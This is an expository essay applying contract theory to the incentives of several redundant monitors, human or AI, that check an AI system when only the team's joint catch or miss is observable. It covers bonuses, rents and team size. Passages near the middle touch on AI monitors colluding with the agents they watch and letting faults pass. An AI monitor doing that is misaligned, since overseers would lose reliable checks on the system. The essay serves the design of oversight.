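# Incentivising redundant AI monitors when only the pooled outcome is observable

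## Several monitors and one observable result

Contract theory is the study, within economics, of how one party, the *principal*, can get others to do work that takes effort and that the principal cannot watch. Here, several monitors look for faults in the same AI system. A monitor can be a person, a firm or another AI model. Only one monitor needs to catch a fault, and the principal pays the monitors but learns only whether any of them caught it.

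Suppose a company has an AI agent that writes code for its payment system, and three reviewers check the agent's changes before every release. Reading the changes properly takes an afternoon, while skimming them takes ten minutes. The reviewers submit one joint report. If the changes contain a fault, either the report names it or customers run into it a week after the release. The company therefore learns whether the three reviewers together caught the fault, but not who read the changes properly and who skimmed them.

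A reviewer who earns a flat fee has no financial reason to read, since the fee is the same whether or not they do. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024), a survey for computer scientists, explains the standard remedy, which is to make pay depend on something the principal can observe. Here the company can observe only one result, which depends on all three reviewers.

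### The model

*Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) models this kind of situation with two choices and two outcomes. Monitor i either works, at a cost c_i, or shirks, at no cost. The work is *hidden effort*, which the principal cannot see or write into a contract. A monitor who works catches the fault with probability d_i. One who shirks catches it with a lower probability g_i, because even a cursory check sometimes finds a fault. The team as a whole then succeeds, which is worth v to the principal, or fails, which is worth nothing.

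A *contract* is a promise, made before anyone starts work, of what each monitor will receive for each outcome. With two outcomes and no pay for failure, the contract is just one number per monitor, p_i, the payment to monitor i if the team succeeds. Everyone in the model is risk neutral, meaning they care about the average amount of money they receive and not how much it varies.

What makes this a model of redundant monitors is the *OR rule*: the team succeeds if any member succeeds, and misses only if every member misses. Write S for the set of monitors who work. If the monitors' misses are independent, so that one monitor's miss says nothing about whether the next will miss too, the team's miss probability M(S) is a product of individual ones:

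M(S) = [product of (1 − d_i) over monitors who work] × [product of (1 − g_i) over monitors who shirk]

The success probability is t(S) = 1 − M(S).

Let each of the three reviewers have an effort cost of 1, catch three faults in four when reading and none when skimming, and let every release contain a fault. (Babaioff and colleagues require a shirker to have at least some chance of success; zero keeps the fractions simple.)

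| Reviewers who read | Chance that the team catches the fault | Added by the last reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 15/16 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 63/64 | 3/64 |

The last column gives the *marginal contribution*, which most of the theory depends on. It is the rise in the team's success probability when one monitor works instead of shirking, with the other monitors' choices held fixed. Under the OR rule it equals (d_i − g_i) multiplied by the probability that all the other monitors miss, because monitor i's effort matters only in those cases. Such cases are rarer when the other monitors are better.

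A third reviewer who knows that the other two are reading carefully has little reason to do the same. Out of 64 faulty releases, the other two will catch the fault in 60, and the third will catch it in three of the remaining four. The third reviewer therefore does the full work 64 times to change the result three times, while any bonus for success arrives in 60 of those releases whether or not the third reviewer does the work. Relying on the others in this way is called *free-riding*, and a reviewer who is neither lazy nor acting in bad faith may still do it out of a dislike of unpaid work.

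Economists call monitors like these *substitutes*, because each one adds less value as more of the others work. The opposite case is the AND rule, where the project succeeds only if every member's task does. Babaioff and colleagues work through both rules for two agents who succeed with probability 3/4 when they work and 1/4 when they shirk. Under OR, the first agent to work adds 3/8 to the chance of success and the second adds 1/8, so an agent has less reason to work when the other does. Under AND, the first adds 1/8 and the second adds 3/8, so an agent has more reason to work when the other does.

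Since each monitor's best choice depends on what the others do, a contract puts the monitors into a game. The model predicts that they will settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no single monitor would gain by switching. Suppose the company promises each of the three reviewers 10 if the team catches the fault. If all three read, reading adds 10 × 3/64, or about 0.47, to each reviewer's expected pay but costs 1 in effort, so one of them stops. With two readers, it adds 10 × 3/16, or about 1.9, so both keep reading. The equilibrium therefore has exactly two readers, and the third reviewer gets the same bonus without reading. The contract doesn't determine which reviewer that will be. Where a contract allows more than one equilibrium, Babaioff and colleagues let the principal suggest the one it prefers and assume that the agents follow the suggestion, which is generous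 to the principal.

Another assumption is *limited liability*, which means that payments cannot be negative, so the principal can withhold a bonus but cannot fine anyone. Without it, the company's problem would nearly vanish. The company could pay each reviewer 4/3 after a catch and charge each of them 20 after a miss. A reviewer who reads alongside two other readers would then receive 1 on average, exactly the cost of the effort, while one who skims would receive 0 on average. Both options leave the reviewer with 0 after subtracting the cost of effort, so a slightly larger fine would make reading the better choice, and the company would have three careful reviewers for the cost of their effort. However, few reviewers would agree to such a fine, and even fewer could pay it.

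The effect of ruling out fines is easier to see with an idea that Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), presents as central to the subject. The best contract uses the outcome as statistical evidence of effort, basing pay on how much likelier that outcome is if the agent worked than if the agent shirked. When the other two reviewers in the team read, a catch is only 1.05 times as likely if the third reads as if the third skims (63/64 against 60/64), while a miss is four times as likely if the third skims. Misses are therefore the strong evidence about effort, but under limited liability the harshest thing the principal can do after a miss is to pay nothing. It has to create the whole incentive by rewarding catches, which are weak evidence. Babaioff and colleagues name limited liability as the reason their principal falls short of the ideal result even though nobody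 in the model minds risk.

### Where the model comes from

Economists studied how to pay teams long before anyone thought of applying the problem to AI systems. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that firms exist to monitor the effort of people who work in teams. In their account, an owner who knows who did what can pay each worker for their effort and keep what is left. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes how Holmström then removed the monitoring from this account.

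Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, started from a partnership that divides everything it earns among its members. Border's (2004) lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, give the argument in an intuitive form. Suppose one partner works slightly less and output falls slightly. Nobody knows who slackened, so the sharing rule has to cut everyone's pay, and each partner's cut has to be large enough to deter that partner from slackening. With n partners, the cuts must add up to roughly n times the lost output. But the partnership pays out exactly what it earns, so total pay can fall only by the lost output. Hence no sharing rule gets the partners to the efficient level of effort.

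A party who keeps the money when the team falls short can solve this problem. Each member receives a bonus slightly above the cost of their effort if output reaches the target and nothing if it does not, so one person's slacking loses everyone the bonus. Holmström assigned this role to the principal, who in his account has to administer a scheme that does not balance the budget but need not watch anyone.

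That fix requires any slacking to show up as a shortfall. It does in Border's version, where output involves no luck, but not with redundant monitors. When one of three reviewers skims, the team still catches the fault 15 times in 16. If the principal offers each reviewer 1.1 when the team catches the fault, slightly more than the effort costs, a reviewer who skims while the other two work loses about 0.05 in expected pay and saves 1 in effort. The principal therefore has to promise much more than the cost of the effort, and how much more depends on how good the other reviewers are.

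In a 2004 paper, the economist Eyal Winter made the outcome depend partly on chance and looked for the lowest payments under which everybody works. His lecture slides on the paper, *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), describe a project of the AND kind, in which every task must succeed. He also required that everyone work in the *only* Nash equilibrium, which rules out another equilibrium where people shirk because they expect others to. Identical workers must then get different pay. With three workers whose effort costs 1 each, and whose tasks succeed half the time if they shirk, the lowest bonuses are 8, 4 and 2. The first worker gets enough to work even if nobody else does. The second, knowing this, needs only enough to work alongside one colleague, and the third needs only enough to work alongside two.

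The ladder depends on each worker's effort making the next worker's effort more valuable. Winter shows that complete inequality of this kind is necessary exactly when the team has increasing returns, where each further worker adds more than the one before. Under the OR rule, each further monitor adds less than the one before, so this result does not carry over to redundant monitors, although most of his set-up does.

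The OR case entered the literature in 2006 with *Combinatorial Agency*, by the computer scientists Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan. They dropped the requirement that every agent must work, so the principal can pay only some of the available agents and may do better that way. The main difficulty in their model is choosing which agents to pay, and the right payments are then easy to work out. They studied the AND and OR rules as the two basic examples. Winter joined them for the 2012 version, which generalises his model and supplies most of the results on OR teams that matter for monitoring.

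### What effort means for a person, a firm and an AI model

Holmström warns in his lecture against taking the word "effort" literally. His examples of agents are an employee, a lawyer, a doctor and a chief executive, and few people worry that a chief executive works too few hours. In the model, effort is any action that helps the principal but burdens the agent, and that the principal cannot observe.

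For an employee who reviews an AI system's output, effort is mostly attention, such as following the logic of a change instead of just checking that it looks normal, or running a test that will probably pass. This is tedious, and the employee's other work piles up.

For a vendor, such as an outside firm hired to probe a model for dangerous behaviour, effort means the resources it assigns to the job. It can send senior staff or juniors with a checklist. Babaioff and colleagues described a similar case in 2006, in which a task runs on shared servers that each give it an unknown share of their processing power. A company that sells automated monitoring could likewise run a smaller model than the client supposes, and on most days the client would see no difference.

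For an AI model, the natural counterpart of effort is the amount of checking behind a verdict, such as how many files it opened, which tests it ran, and how far it followed a suspicion before answering "no fault found". Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give reasons why a supervisor cannot directly observe this checking. Each agent works from its own limited context, which the supervisor does not share. Its weights are hard to interpret, even for someone with access to them. Its explanation for a decision typically comes after the fact, with the reasoning itself partly or wholly hidden.

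An operator can partly observe a model's effort by counting the tokens it produced or logging its tool calls, which is more than most employers know about how a human reviewer works. But a long trace can be padding, and the token count doesn't directly measure care. The analogy between human reviewers and AI monitors is weaker for payment, since the closest thing to a bonus for a model is a reward signal in training.

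### Why the principal may see only the pooled result

Code-review tools often record who wrote which comment, and a principal with a usable record of each monitor's catches should use it. The hard case is when the principal can observe only the pooled outcome, which can happen in several ordinary ways.

The monitors may submit a merged report, as the three reviewers did, or work in a shared channel where one monitor's vague concern leads another to the bug. Software may combine their signals into a single alarm that goes off when any detector fires. Individual records may also exist but take too much work to interpret. If three monitors each file forty warnings and one of those warnings describes the real fault in different words, someone has to spend hours deciding who deserves the credit.

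The economic term "hidden" covers more than effort that nobody can see. In their 2006 paper, Babaioff and colleagues also count effort as "invisible" if it is costly to determine, cannot be measured precisely, or would not stand up in court as the basis for a payment. A manager may know which reviewer skims and still be unable to base a contract on that knowledge.

### From the model to AI oversight

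None of these works applies the OR contract to the oversight of AI systems, so we have to make the connection ourselves. The 2006 paper comes closest, since one of its applications is a firm that hires many individuals or other firms to test a system but can't fully monitor what each contributes. Dütting and colleagues describe moral hazard as an obstacle to delegation to "human (or AI) agents" and expect contract theory to matter more as AI agents take on complex tasks, but they are discussing contracts in general. Rauba and colleagues treat systems of AI agents as principal-agent problems, but their supervisor sees every agent's output before combining them, and so knows more than a principal who sees only the pooled result.

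Applied to AI monitoring, the model's agents become monitors, a successful project becomes a caught fault, and v becomes the harm that the catch prevents. Three of the model's assumptions may not hold in this setting.

Babaioff and colleagues take the success probability of every possible team as given, but ask in a footnote where anyone would get such numbers for an open-ended collaborative project. The same question applies to d_i and g_i for a reviewer of AI-written code.

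The monitors may also not be independent, especially if they are AI models with similar training. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that some alignment proposals rely on independent AI models that monitor one another, and lists the precise definition of independence these proposals need as an open problem.

The third assumption is that a monitor dislikes effort but has no other stake in the outcome, so it never wants a fault to get through. AISI also asks how to prevent collusion between AI agents and the system that monitors them. A bonus for catching faults is a poor way to do this, because a monitor will let a fault pass if it gains more from doing so than the bonus is worth. The OR contract deals with monitors that would rather avoid effort. This is probably a more common problem than collusion among human reviewers, but whether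 the same is true of AI monitors is an empirical question.

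## The smallest payment that keeps every monitor working

A bonus of 10 kept two of the three reviewers reading while the third skimmed. To keep all three reading, the company has to raise the bonus until each reviewer is better off reading than skimming, even when both colleagues read carefully.

The third reviewer's reading changes the result in only three of every 64 faulty releases. The reviewer therefore earns three extra bonuses for 64 afternoons of work, which is worthwhile only if each bonus is worth at least 64/3, or about 21.3, afternoons of work.

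*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) describes a similar problem, in which a single worker is paid for success but does not know how hard the task is. The worker has to allow for the risk that the task is impossible, so that effort earns nothing, or trivial, so that the payment would have come anyway. Redundancy makes most tasks trivial in this sense, because another monitor has usually caught the fault already.

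### Deriving the payment

Suppose the principal wants the monitors in the set S to work, and the others in S are doing so. If monitor i works as well, it receives p_i with probability t(S) and bears the cost c_i. If it shirks, it receives p_i with the lower probability t(S without i) and bears no cost. Working is at least as good when

p_i × t(S) − c_i ≥ p_i × t(S without i)

The difference between the two probabilities is monitor i's marginal contribution, so the condition becomes

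p_i ≥ c_i / (marginal contribution of i)

A monitor paid exactly the minimum is indifferent between working and not working, and is assumed to work. A real company would pay slightly more so that the monitor prefers to work. Monitors outside S are paid nothing, so they have no reason to work.

A cheaper scheme might conceivably pay something after a miss too. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Contracts*, rule this out with a short proof. Let q_i be the payment to monitor i after a miss. Working now raises the chance of receiving p_i and lowers the chance of receiving q_i by the same amount, so the condition becomes

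(p_i − q_i) × (marginal contribution of i) ≥ c_i

Only the gap between the two payments affects the monitor's choice. If the company pays each reviewer 5 after a miss, it has to pay 5 more after a catch to keep the gap at 64/3. Each reviewer then receives an extra 5 whatever the outcome, which raises the company's costs without increasing the incentive to read. The cheapest contract therefore sets q_i to zero, the lowest value that limited liability allows, and p_i to the cost divided by the marginal contribution.

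The same proof shows that a principal can motivate a team if and only if every member whose effort is costly adds something to the chance of success. If one reviewer caught every fault, a second would add nothing, and no bonus, however large, would give the second a reason to read.

The principal also doesn't need to pay monitors extra to sign up. As Babaioff and colleagues note, a monitor can't lose by accepting if shirking takes no effort and it can't be fined.

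### A bonus or a share of the value

Many papers in this field write the payment as a share of the principal's reward. When there are only two outcomes and one is worth nothing, a share is equivalent to a fixed bonus. If catching a fault is worth 200 to the company, a bonus of 64/3 is the same contract as a share of about 10.7%. Feldman's survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) and *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) both use shares for this reason.

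The equivalence depends on there being only two outcomes. If the company also cared how early the reviewers caught a fault, a fixed share would tie the pay for a late catch to the pay for an early one, and some other schedule might be cheaper. But Dütting and colleagues show in *Multi-Agent Contracts* that shares give the principal the best worst-case guarantee when it knows only the average reward that each team would produce.

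Shares also make it easy to see when a team is too expensive. In an example from *Multi-Agent Contracts*, each of two workers has an effort cost equal to a quarter of the reward. One worker alone succeeds half the time and both together succeed three-quarters of the time, so the second adds 25 percentage points. To get both to work, the principal would have to promise each the entire reward.

### Rent

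A monitor's *rent* is its expected payment minus the cost of its effort. Under the cheapest contract it equals

rent of i = c_i × t(S without i) / (marginal contribution of i)

Monitor i's rent is the payment p_i multiplied by the probability that the team succeeds without monitor i's effort. This is what the monitor would collect on average by shirking. The principal has to leave the monitor at least that much, because shirking is always available.

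For identical reviewers with an effort cost of 1 and a detection rate of 3/4, the payments are as follows.

| Reviewers who read | Added by each one's effort | Bonus after a catch, each | Expected pay, each | Rent, each | Expected pay, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 4/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/16 | 16/3 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 3/64 | 64/3 | 21 | 20 | 63 |
| 4 | 3/256 | 256/3 | 85 | 84 | 340 |

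A reviewer working alone gets no rent, because in this example a lone reviewer who skims never catches anything, so never earns the bonus. With three reviewers reading, each expects to receive 21 for effort that costs 1. If the company could see who was reading, it would pay them 3 in total instead of 63.

Even a lone monitor earns a rent if faults sometimes come to light without effort. In the two-agent OR example from Babaioff and colleagues, an agent who shirks still succeeds one time in four. If the principal pays only one of the two, the bonus is 8/3 and the expected payment is 13/6, again for an effort cost of 1. The payment exceeds the effort cost because the team would succeed 7 times in 16 with nobody working, and the paid agent would still receive the bonus.

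Competition for the job doesn't remove the rent, even though plenty of people would like to be paid 21 for work that costs them 1. Suppose a candidate offers to replace the third reviewer for a bonus of 10. The company should turn the offer down, because a bonus of 10 is too small to make a third reviewer read. The candidate would skim once hired, whatever they had promised. The bonus has to be high enough to make reviewers read once they have the job, not because reviewers are scarce.

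Reviewers who care about the result need a smaller bonus. One who personally values a catch at 5 needs a bonus of 16.3 instead of 21.3, and one who values it at more than 21.3 would read without a bonus. Babaioff and colleagues mention models with this kind of motivation but leave it out of their own.

### Why the payment grows geometrically

Each additional reviewer in the table multiplies the bonus by four. A reviewer's effort affects the outcome only when everyone else misses, and each added reviewer makes that a quarter as likely, so the bonus must grow to compensate. For identical monitors, each addition multiplies the bonus by 1 / (1 − d), where d is the detection rate of a monitor who works.

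The required bonus grows faster with team size when the monitors are better. Monitors that each catch half of all faults need bonuses of 2, 4 and 8 in teams of one, two and three. Monitors that each catch nine in ten need about 1.1, 11 and 111, because two of them leave almost nothing for a third to find.

It's also possible to write the payment in terms of the whole team's miss probability M(S):

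p_i = c_i × (1 − d_i) / [(d_i − g_i) × M(S)]

In the running example the bonus is 1 / (3 × M(S)), so it is inversely proportional to the team's miss rate. A fourth reviewer raises the catch rate from 98.4% to 99.6% for one more unit of effort, but the expected wage bill rises from 63 to 340. The best team size therefore depends on how much a catch is worth.

Oddly, when two reviewers have the same effort cost, the formula gives the weaker one a larger bonus. Suppose one reviewer catches nine faults in ten, another catches one in two, and both have an effort cost of 1. The better reviewer's effort adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the chance of success, and the weaker one's adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Their bonuses are therefore about 2.2 and 20, a ninefold difference. The weaker reviewer is much harder to motivate because they can rely on a very good colleague.

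None of this happens under the AND rule, where every team member has to succeed. In the two-agent examples from Babaioff and colleagues, having a second agent work lowers the bonus each one needs from 8 to 8/3 under the AND rule, but raises it from 8/3 to 8 under the OR rule.

### Why reading is the best choice whatever the others do

So far each reviewer has assumed that the others are reading. Reviewers who work separately may not know whether that's true, but a bonus of 64/3 is enough to keep each of them reading either way.

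| Other reviewers who read | Payoff from reading, after effort | Payoff from skimming | Advantage of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Reading is never worse for a monitor than skimming, and it is strictly better if either of the other two skims. Game theorists call such a choice *weakly dominant*. Reading is weakly dominant here because monitors are substitutes, so a monitor's effort matters least when the others all read. The company sets the bonus to be just enough in that case, so it is more than enough if a colleague skims.

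*Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proves this for every team with diminishing returns in which effort is costly and each paid agent receives at least the minimum. The monitors' misses don't have to be independent, because the OR rule produces diminishing returns even when monitors tend to miss the same faults, though this overlap does change the size of the payments. The property can fail if the monitors' tasks build on each other. If one reviewer only investigates what another has flagged, the investigator's effort is worth nothing when the first reviewer skims, and the job no longer follows the OR rule.

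In the first row of the table, where the bonus is exactly 64/3, a reviewer with two careful colleagues gets 20 from either reading or skimming, so there are also equilibria in which two reviewers read and one skims. Any small addition to the bonus eliminates them. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and Discrimination: A Functional Optimization Approach*, proves more generally that when workers are substitutes, adding any amount, however small, to the minimum payments makes "everybody works" the only equilibrium. In an OR team, dropping Babaioff and colleagues' generous assumption that agents follow the principal's suggestion therefore adds almost nothing to the payments.

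In an OR team, agents who receive at least their minimum payment also keep working when someone else stops. A proof in *Fair Team Contracts* (2025) relies on this for the case where the principal cuts one agent's pay and that agent stops working. If one of the three reviewers falls ill or loses interest, the other two have more reason to read than before.

A tiny margin may not be enough for monitors who learn from experience instead of calculating. A reviewer who skims while the other two read would lose little pay on average and could take a very long time to notice. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) studies the outcomes that such learning can settle into. For substitutes, it shows how to scale up a contract so that every such outcome gives the principal at least a constant fraction of its target profit.

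The extra margin is expensive, though. If the company raises each bonus by 10% and a reviewer's two colleagues are careful, the reviewer's gain from reading rises from 0 to 0.1, but their expected pay rises by 2.1. Most of the extra pay is for faults the others would have caught anyway.

A principal that hires over time may not want everyone it pays to work. *Online Multi-Agent Contracts*, by Dütting and colleagues, studies a setting where agents become available one by one and the principal has to make each offer before knowing who will turn up next. In one example, a weak agent is always available and an excellent one seldom appears. The principal does best by paying the weak agent from the start, then also paying the excellent one if they appear and letting the weak one free-ride. This can earn nearly twice as much as any policy under which every paid agent works. The three reviewers are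 all available from the start, so paying one of them to skim would waste money.

### Why complements need unequal pay

Payments that work well for redundant monitors can fail completely when every task has to succeed. Park and Song (2025), in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, show this with two workers whose tasks must both succeed. A worker who exerts effort always completes their task, while one who shirks completes it with some lower probability.

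Let that lower probability be 1/2 and the cost of effort be 1. A bonus of 2 for each worker is just enough if the other works, since working then raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1. But if the other shirks, working raises it only from 1/4 to 1/2. That adds 0.5 to expected pay for an effort cost of 1, so it's better to shirk too. Both working and both shirking are therefore equilibria, and a worker who is unsure what the other will do has good reason to shirk.

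To rule out the equilibrium in which both workers shirk, the principal has to pay one of them 4, which is enough to make working worthwhile even if the other shirks. The other worker can then count on the first to work, and so needs only 2. The total rises from 4 to 6, and two identical workers receive different pay. The same reasoning gives the bonuses of 8, 4 and 2 that Winter derived for three workers. If the principal didn't need to rule out other equilibria, three bonuses of 2 would be enough, for a total of 6 instead of 14.

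Winter also shows that equal pay works exactly when the last worker to join adds no more to the chance of success than any earlier one did. Redundant monitors always satisfy this condition. In the running example, the three reviewers add 3/4, 3/16 and 3/64, so three equal bonuses based on the last figure are the cheapest way to guarantee that everyone reads.

Small differences between workers also affect pay very differently in teams with complements and teams with redundant workers. In one of Winter's examples with complements, the effort costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the unique best contract still pays about 8, 4 and 2. The bonuses of three otherwise identical redundant monitors with those costs would differ by at most about 0.002%.

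### What limited liability costs the principal

Under the OR rule, the company therefore pays almost nothing to rule out bad equilibria, and its wage bill is large because of limited liability. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* traces the standard model, in which the principal and agent are risk-neutral and the principal cannot charge the agent, to a 1983 paper by David Sappington.

The contract with fines described earlier, which paid each reviewer 4/3 after a catch and charged 20 after a miss, has the same incentives as the bonus of 64/3, because the gap in pay between a catch and a miss is 64/3 under both contracts. The difference is that the company takes back 20 from each reviewer in every case, which equals the rent. It could do the same by charging each reviewer 20 for the job in advance and paying 64/3 after a catch.

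With a single risk-neutral agent, economists call this solution "selling the project to the agent". The agent pays a fixed price up front and keeps everything the project earns, and so has every reason to make the right effort. *Buying Opinions* (2022) notes that this gives the principal the ideal result in the standard model without limited liability. The paper studies an agent paid to acquire information, and it finds that the solution generally fails if the agent can quit after learning something. A reviewer who had read the changes, found nothing and begun to worry about a fine would want to quit, so an advance payment helps only if quitting doesn't refund it.

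Even a partial fine reduces the pay needed. If each reviewer can put up a deposit of 5, the company can cut expected pay per reviewer from 21 to 16 without changing the incentive. Each further unit of deposit saves another unit of pay per reviewer, until the deposit reaches 20 and the rent is gone. A firm with capital can put up such a deposit much more easily than an individual employee can.

### If the monitors dislike risk

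All of these payments are calculated for monitors that care only about average pay. Babaioff and colleagues leave risk-averse agents for later work, but part of the answer follows from the same reasoning. For a risk-averse monitor, each extra unit of money adds less satisfaction than the one before, so the bonus after a catch has to be larger. With limited liability, it's still best to pay nothing after a miss, since any such payment weakens the incentive to avoid one.

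Suppose, for example, that a reviewer's satisfaction equals the square root of the bonus, and effort reduces it by one unit. The required bonuses for teams of one, two and three are then about 1.8, 28 and 455, compared with 1.3, 5.3 and 21.3 for reviewers who don't mind risk. Each new colleague multiplies the bonus by 16 instead of 4. A reviewer with a good salary or savings would probably discount a large bonus less steeply than the square root implies.

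Risk aversion also makes fines less useful. The contract with fines covers the cost of the effort on average, but the payment has a standard deviation of about 2.6. Even a careful reviewer would lose 20 on one faulty release in 64 through bad luck, and a risk-averse one would want extra pay for taking that risk. The company would then have to pay more than the cost of the effort, even if it could impose any fine. An outside firm that reviews thousands of releases could average out these losses and accept much less extra pay than an individual reviewer would.

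## How many monitors are worth paying

Three careful reviewers catch 63 in 64 faults and cost the company 63 in expected pay, while two catch 60 in 64 and cost 10. Whether the third reviewer is worth paying depends on v, the value of catching a fault. Both pay and v are measured in units of the cost of one afternoon's effort.

Suppose again that v is 200. The company does best with two reviewers, which give it an expected profit of 177.5. It would expect to make 149 with one reviewer and 133.9 with three, and to lose about 141 with four. If it could see who was reading and pay exactly the cost of the effort, it would choose four reviewers and make 195.2. Because it can't see effort, it hires half as many, and the share of faults that get through rises from 1 in 256 to 1 in 16.

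### When the next monitor becomes worthwhile

For a team of a given size, profit is a straight line in v. The slope is the team's catch rate, and the line starts below zero by the amount of the wage bill. Larger teams have steeper lines that start lower. The best team at any v is the one with the highest line there, and a *transition* is a value of v at which the best team changes. If the company adds identical monitors one at a time, the transition from k − 1 to k monitors is at

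v_k = (Q_k − Q_(k−1)) / (marginal contribution of the k-th monitor)

where Q_k is the total expected pay of a team of k. The second reviewer raises expected pay from 1 to 10 and adds 3/16 to the catch rate, so v_2 is 9 / (3/16) = 48.

The second reviewer gets 5 of that extra 9, and the other 4 is a raise for the first. When a third reviewer is added, the newcomer expects 21 and the two existing reviewers get 16 more each, so most of the increase goes to raises.

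### One at a time or all at once

For identical monitors under the OR rule, Babaioff and colleagues prove that the principal adds monitors one by one as v rises, so every team size from zero to n is optimal for some range of v. Under the AND rule, the principal switches once, from paying nobody to paying everybody. Both patterns hold whether or not the principal can see effort.

Their two-agent examples, in which an agent succeeds with probability 3/4 when working and 1/4 when shirking, have these transitions:

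| Rule | Agents paid | Value needed, hidden effort | Value needed, observable effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | from 0 to 1 | 52/9 (about 5.8) | 8/3 (about 2.7) |
| OR | from 1 to 2 | 308/3 (about 102.7) | 8 |
| AND | from 0 to 2 | 6 | 4 |

Under the OR rule, the principal's expected profit is 7v/16 if it pays nobody, because agents who shirk still succeed sometimes. Its profit is 13v/16 − 13/6 with one paid agent and 15v/16 − 15 with two. Paying one agent is therefore better than paying none when v exceeds 52/9, but paying two is better than paying one only when v exceeds 308/3 (about 102.7). The second threshold is so much higher because the second agent adds only 1/8 to the chance of success but raises expected pay by almost 13. When v is between 8 and 102.7, the principal pays only one agent, although it would have both work if it could observe effort.

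Under the AND rule, the profits from paying zero, one and two agents are v/16, 3v/16 − 3/2 and 9v/16 − 3. Paying both agents is better than paying nobody once v exceeds 6. Paying only one is better than paying nobody only when v exceeds 12, and it is never the best of the three options.

For a principal to add monitors one at a time as v rises, each new monitor must cost more per point of extra success than the one before. Diminishing returns guarantee this when effort is observable, because every monitor then costs the same, but not when effort is hidden. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with four agents, where the probability of success rises from almost 0 to about 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 as each agent is added. The third agent is very expensive because each member's effort changes the outcome only a quarter as often in a team of three as in a team of two, so all three need a much larger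 bonus. The fourth adds about as much to the probability of success as the third, so it hardly changes anyone's bonus. A principal willing to pay for a third agent therefore wants a fourth as well, and jumps from two to four when v reaches about 182.

When redundant monitors are equally able and miss independently, each added monitor multiplies the required bonus by the same factor, (1 − g)/(1 − d), so the principal never skips a team size. With unequal monitors, the principal also has to choose which ones to pay, and the sequence of best teams can be far longer.

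The number of agents worth paying jumps from none to all only if every partial team costs more than the full team per unit of success probability it adds. The AND rule guarantees this because each agent's expected pay is the same whatever the team's size. In the two-agent example, that pay is 3/2. Paying one agent raises the chance of success by 1/8 at a cost of 3/2, while paying both raises it by 1/2 at a cost of 3.

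A company worried about false alarms might act only when most of its monitors agree, rather than when any one does or all do. Babaioff and colleagues simulated this majority rule with five agents in 2006 but couldn't solve it analytically. When agents who shirk rarely succeed, the principal at first pays nobody. As success becomes more valuable, it goes straight to paying three agents, the smallest majority, and then adds the fourth and fifth one at a time.

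### Why hidden effort roughly halves the team

In the running example, where a reviewer who skims catches nothing, the thresholds are as follows.

| Reviewer | Value needed, hidden effort | Value needed, observable effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Second | 48 | 5.33 |
| Third | 1,131 | 21.3 |
| Fourth | 23,637 | 85.3 |

The first reviewer has the same threshold in both columns because a lone reviewer gets no rent. After that, each threshold in the right-hand column is four times the previous one, since each new reviewer finds a quarter as many extra faults. In the hidden-effort column the thresholds grow by factors of 36, 24 and 21. These factors keep falling towards 16, as the general formula shows:

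v_k = 4^k × [4^(k−1) × (3k + 1) − 1] / 9

The factor of 16 is 4 × 4, because the bonuses grow fourfold as well. When v is already large and rises 16-fold, a company that can see effort adds two reviewers, while a company that can't adds about one. The company that can't see effort therefore ends up with a team about half as big.

The same comparison determines how the team's miss probability, M, falls as v rises. The benefit of another reviewer is proportional to v × M. If effort is observable, the cost of another reviewer is constant, so the company hires until v × M falls to a fixed level, which makes M proportional to 1/v. If effort is hidden, that cost is roughly proportional to 1/M, so the company hires until v × M is comparable to 1/M, which makes M roughly proportional to 1/√v. The decline is slightly slower than this, because a larger team also has more people whose bonuses have to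 rise.

| Value of a catch | Team, hidden effort | Faults missed | Team, observable effort | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 in 16 | 4 | 1 in 256 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 1 in 64 | 7 | 1 in 16,384 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

If catching a fault becomes ten thousand times more valuable, the company that can't see effort cuts its misses by a factor of 64, while the company that can see effort cuts them by a factor of 4,096.

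The company doesn't need a good estimate of v, because two reviewers is the right number for any value between 48 and 1,131. But under the AND rule, a small error in the estimate can matter a great deal if v is near the threshold. Babaioff and colleagues suggest looking for this difference in real organisations, where teams of substitutes should grow or shrink gradually as the value of a project changes, while teams of complements should sometimes appear or vanish all at once.

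These results assume that the principal wants each monitor either to work every time or not to work at all. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2014), in *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency*, drop this assumption and let agents choose at random whether to work. Under the OR rule this can help the principal, since a reviewer whose colleague sometimes skims needs a smaller bonus. At v = 48 in the running example, the company can make about 1.7% more with two reviewers who each read 92% of the time than with one or two who always read. The largest gain Babaioff and colleagues found in an OR team was 2.3%, and they prove that there is no gain under the AND rule. The arrangement is also fragile, because it works only if the bonus leaves each reviewer exactly indifferent between reading and skimming.

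### The price of unobservability

The *price of unobservability* is the largest ratio, over all values of v, of the principal's profit when it can observe effort to its profit when it can't. Babaioff and colleagues prove that this largest ratio always occurs at a transition, so finding it takes only a few calculations.

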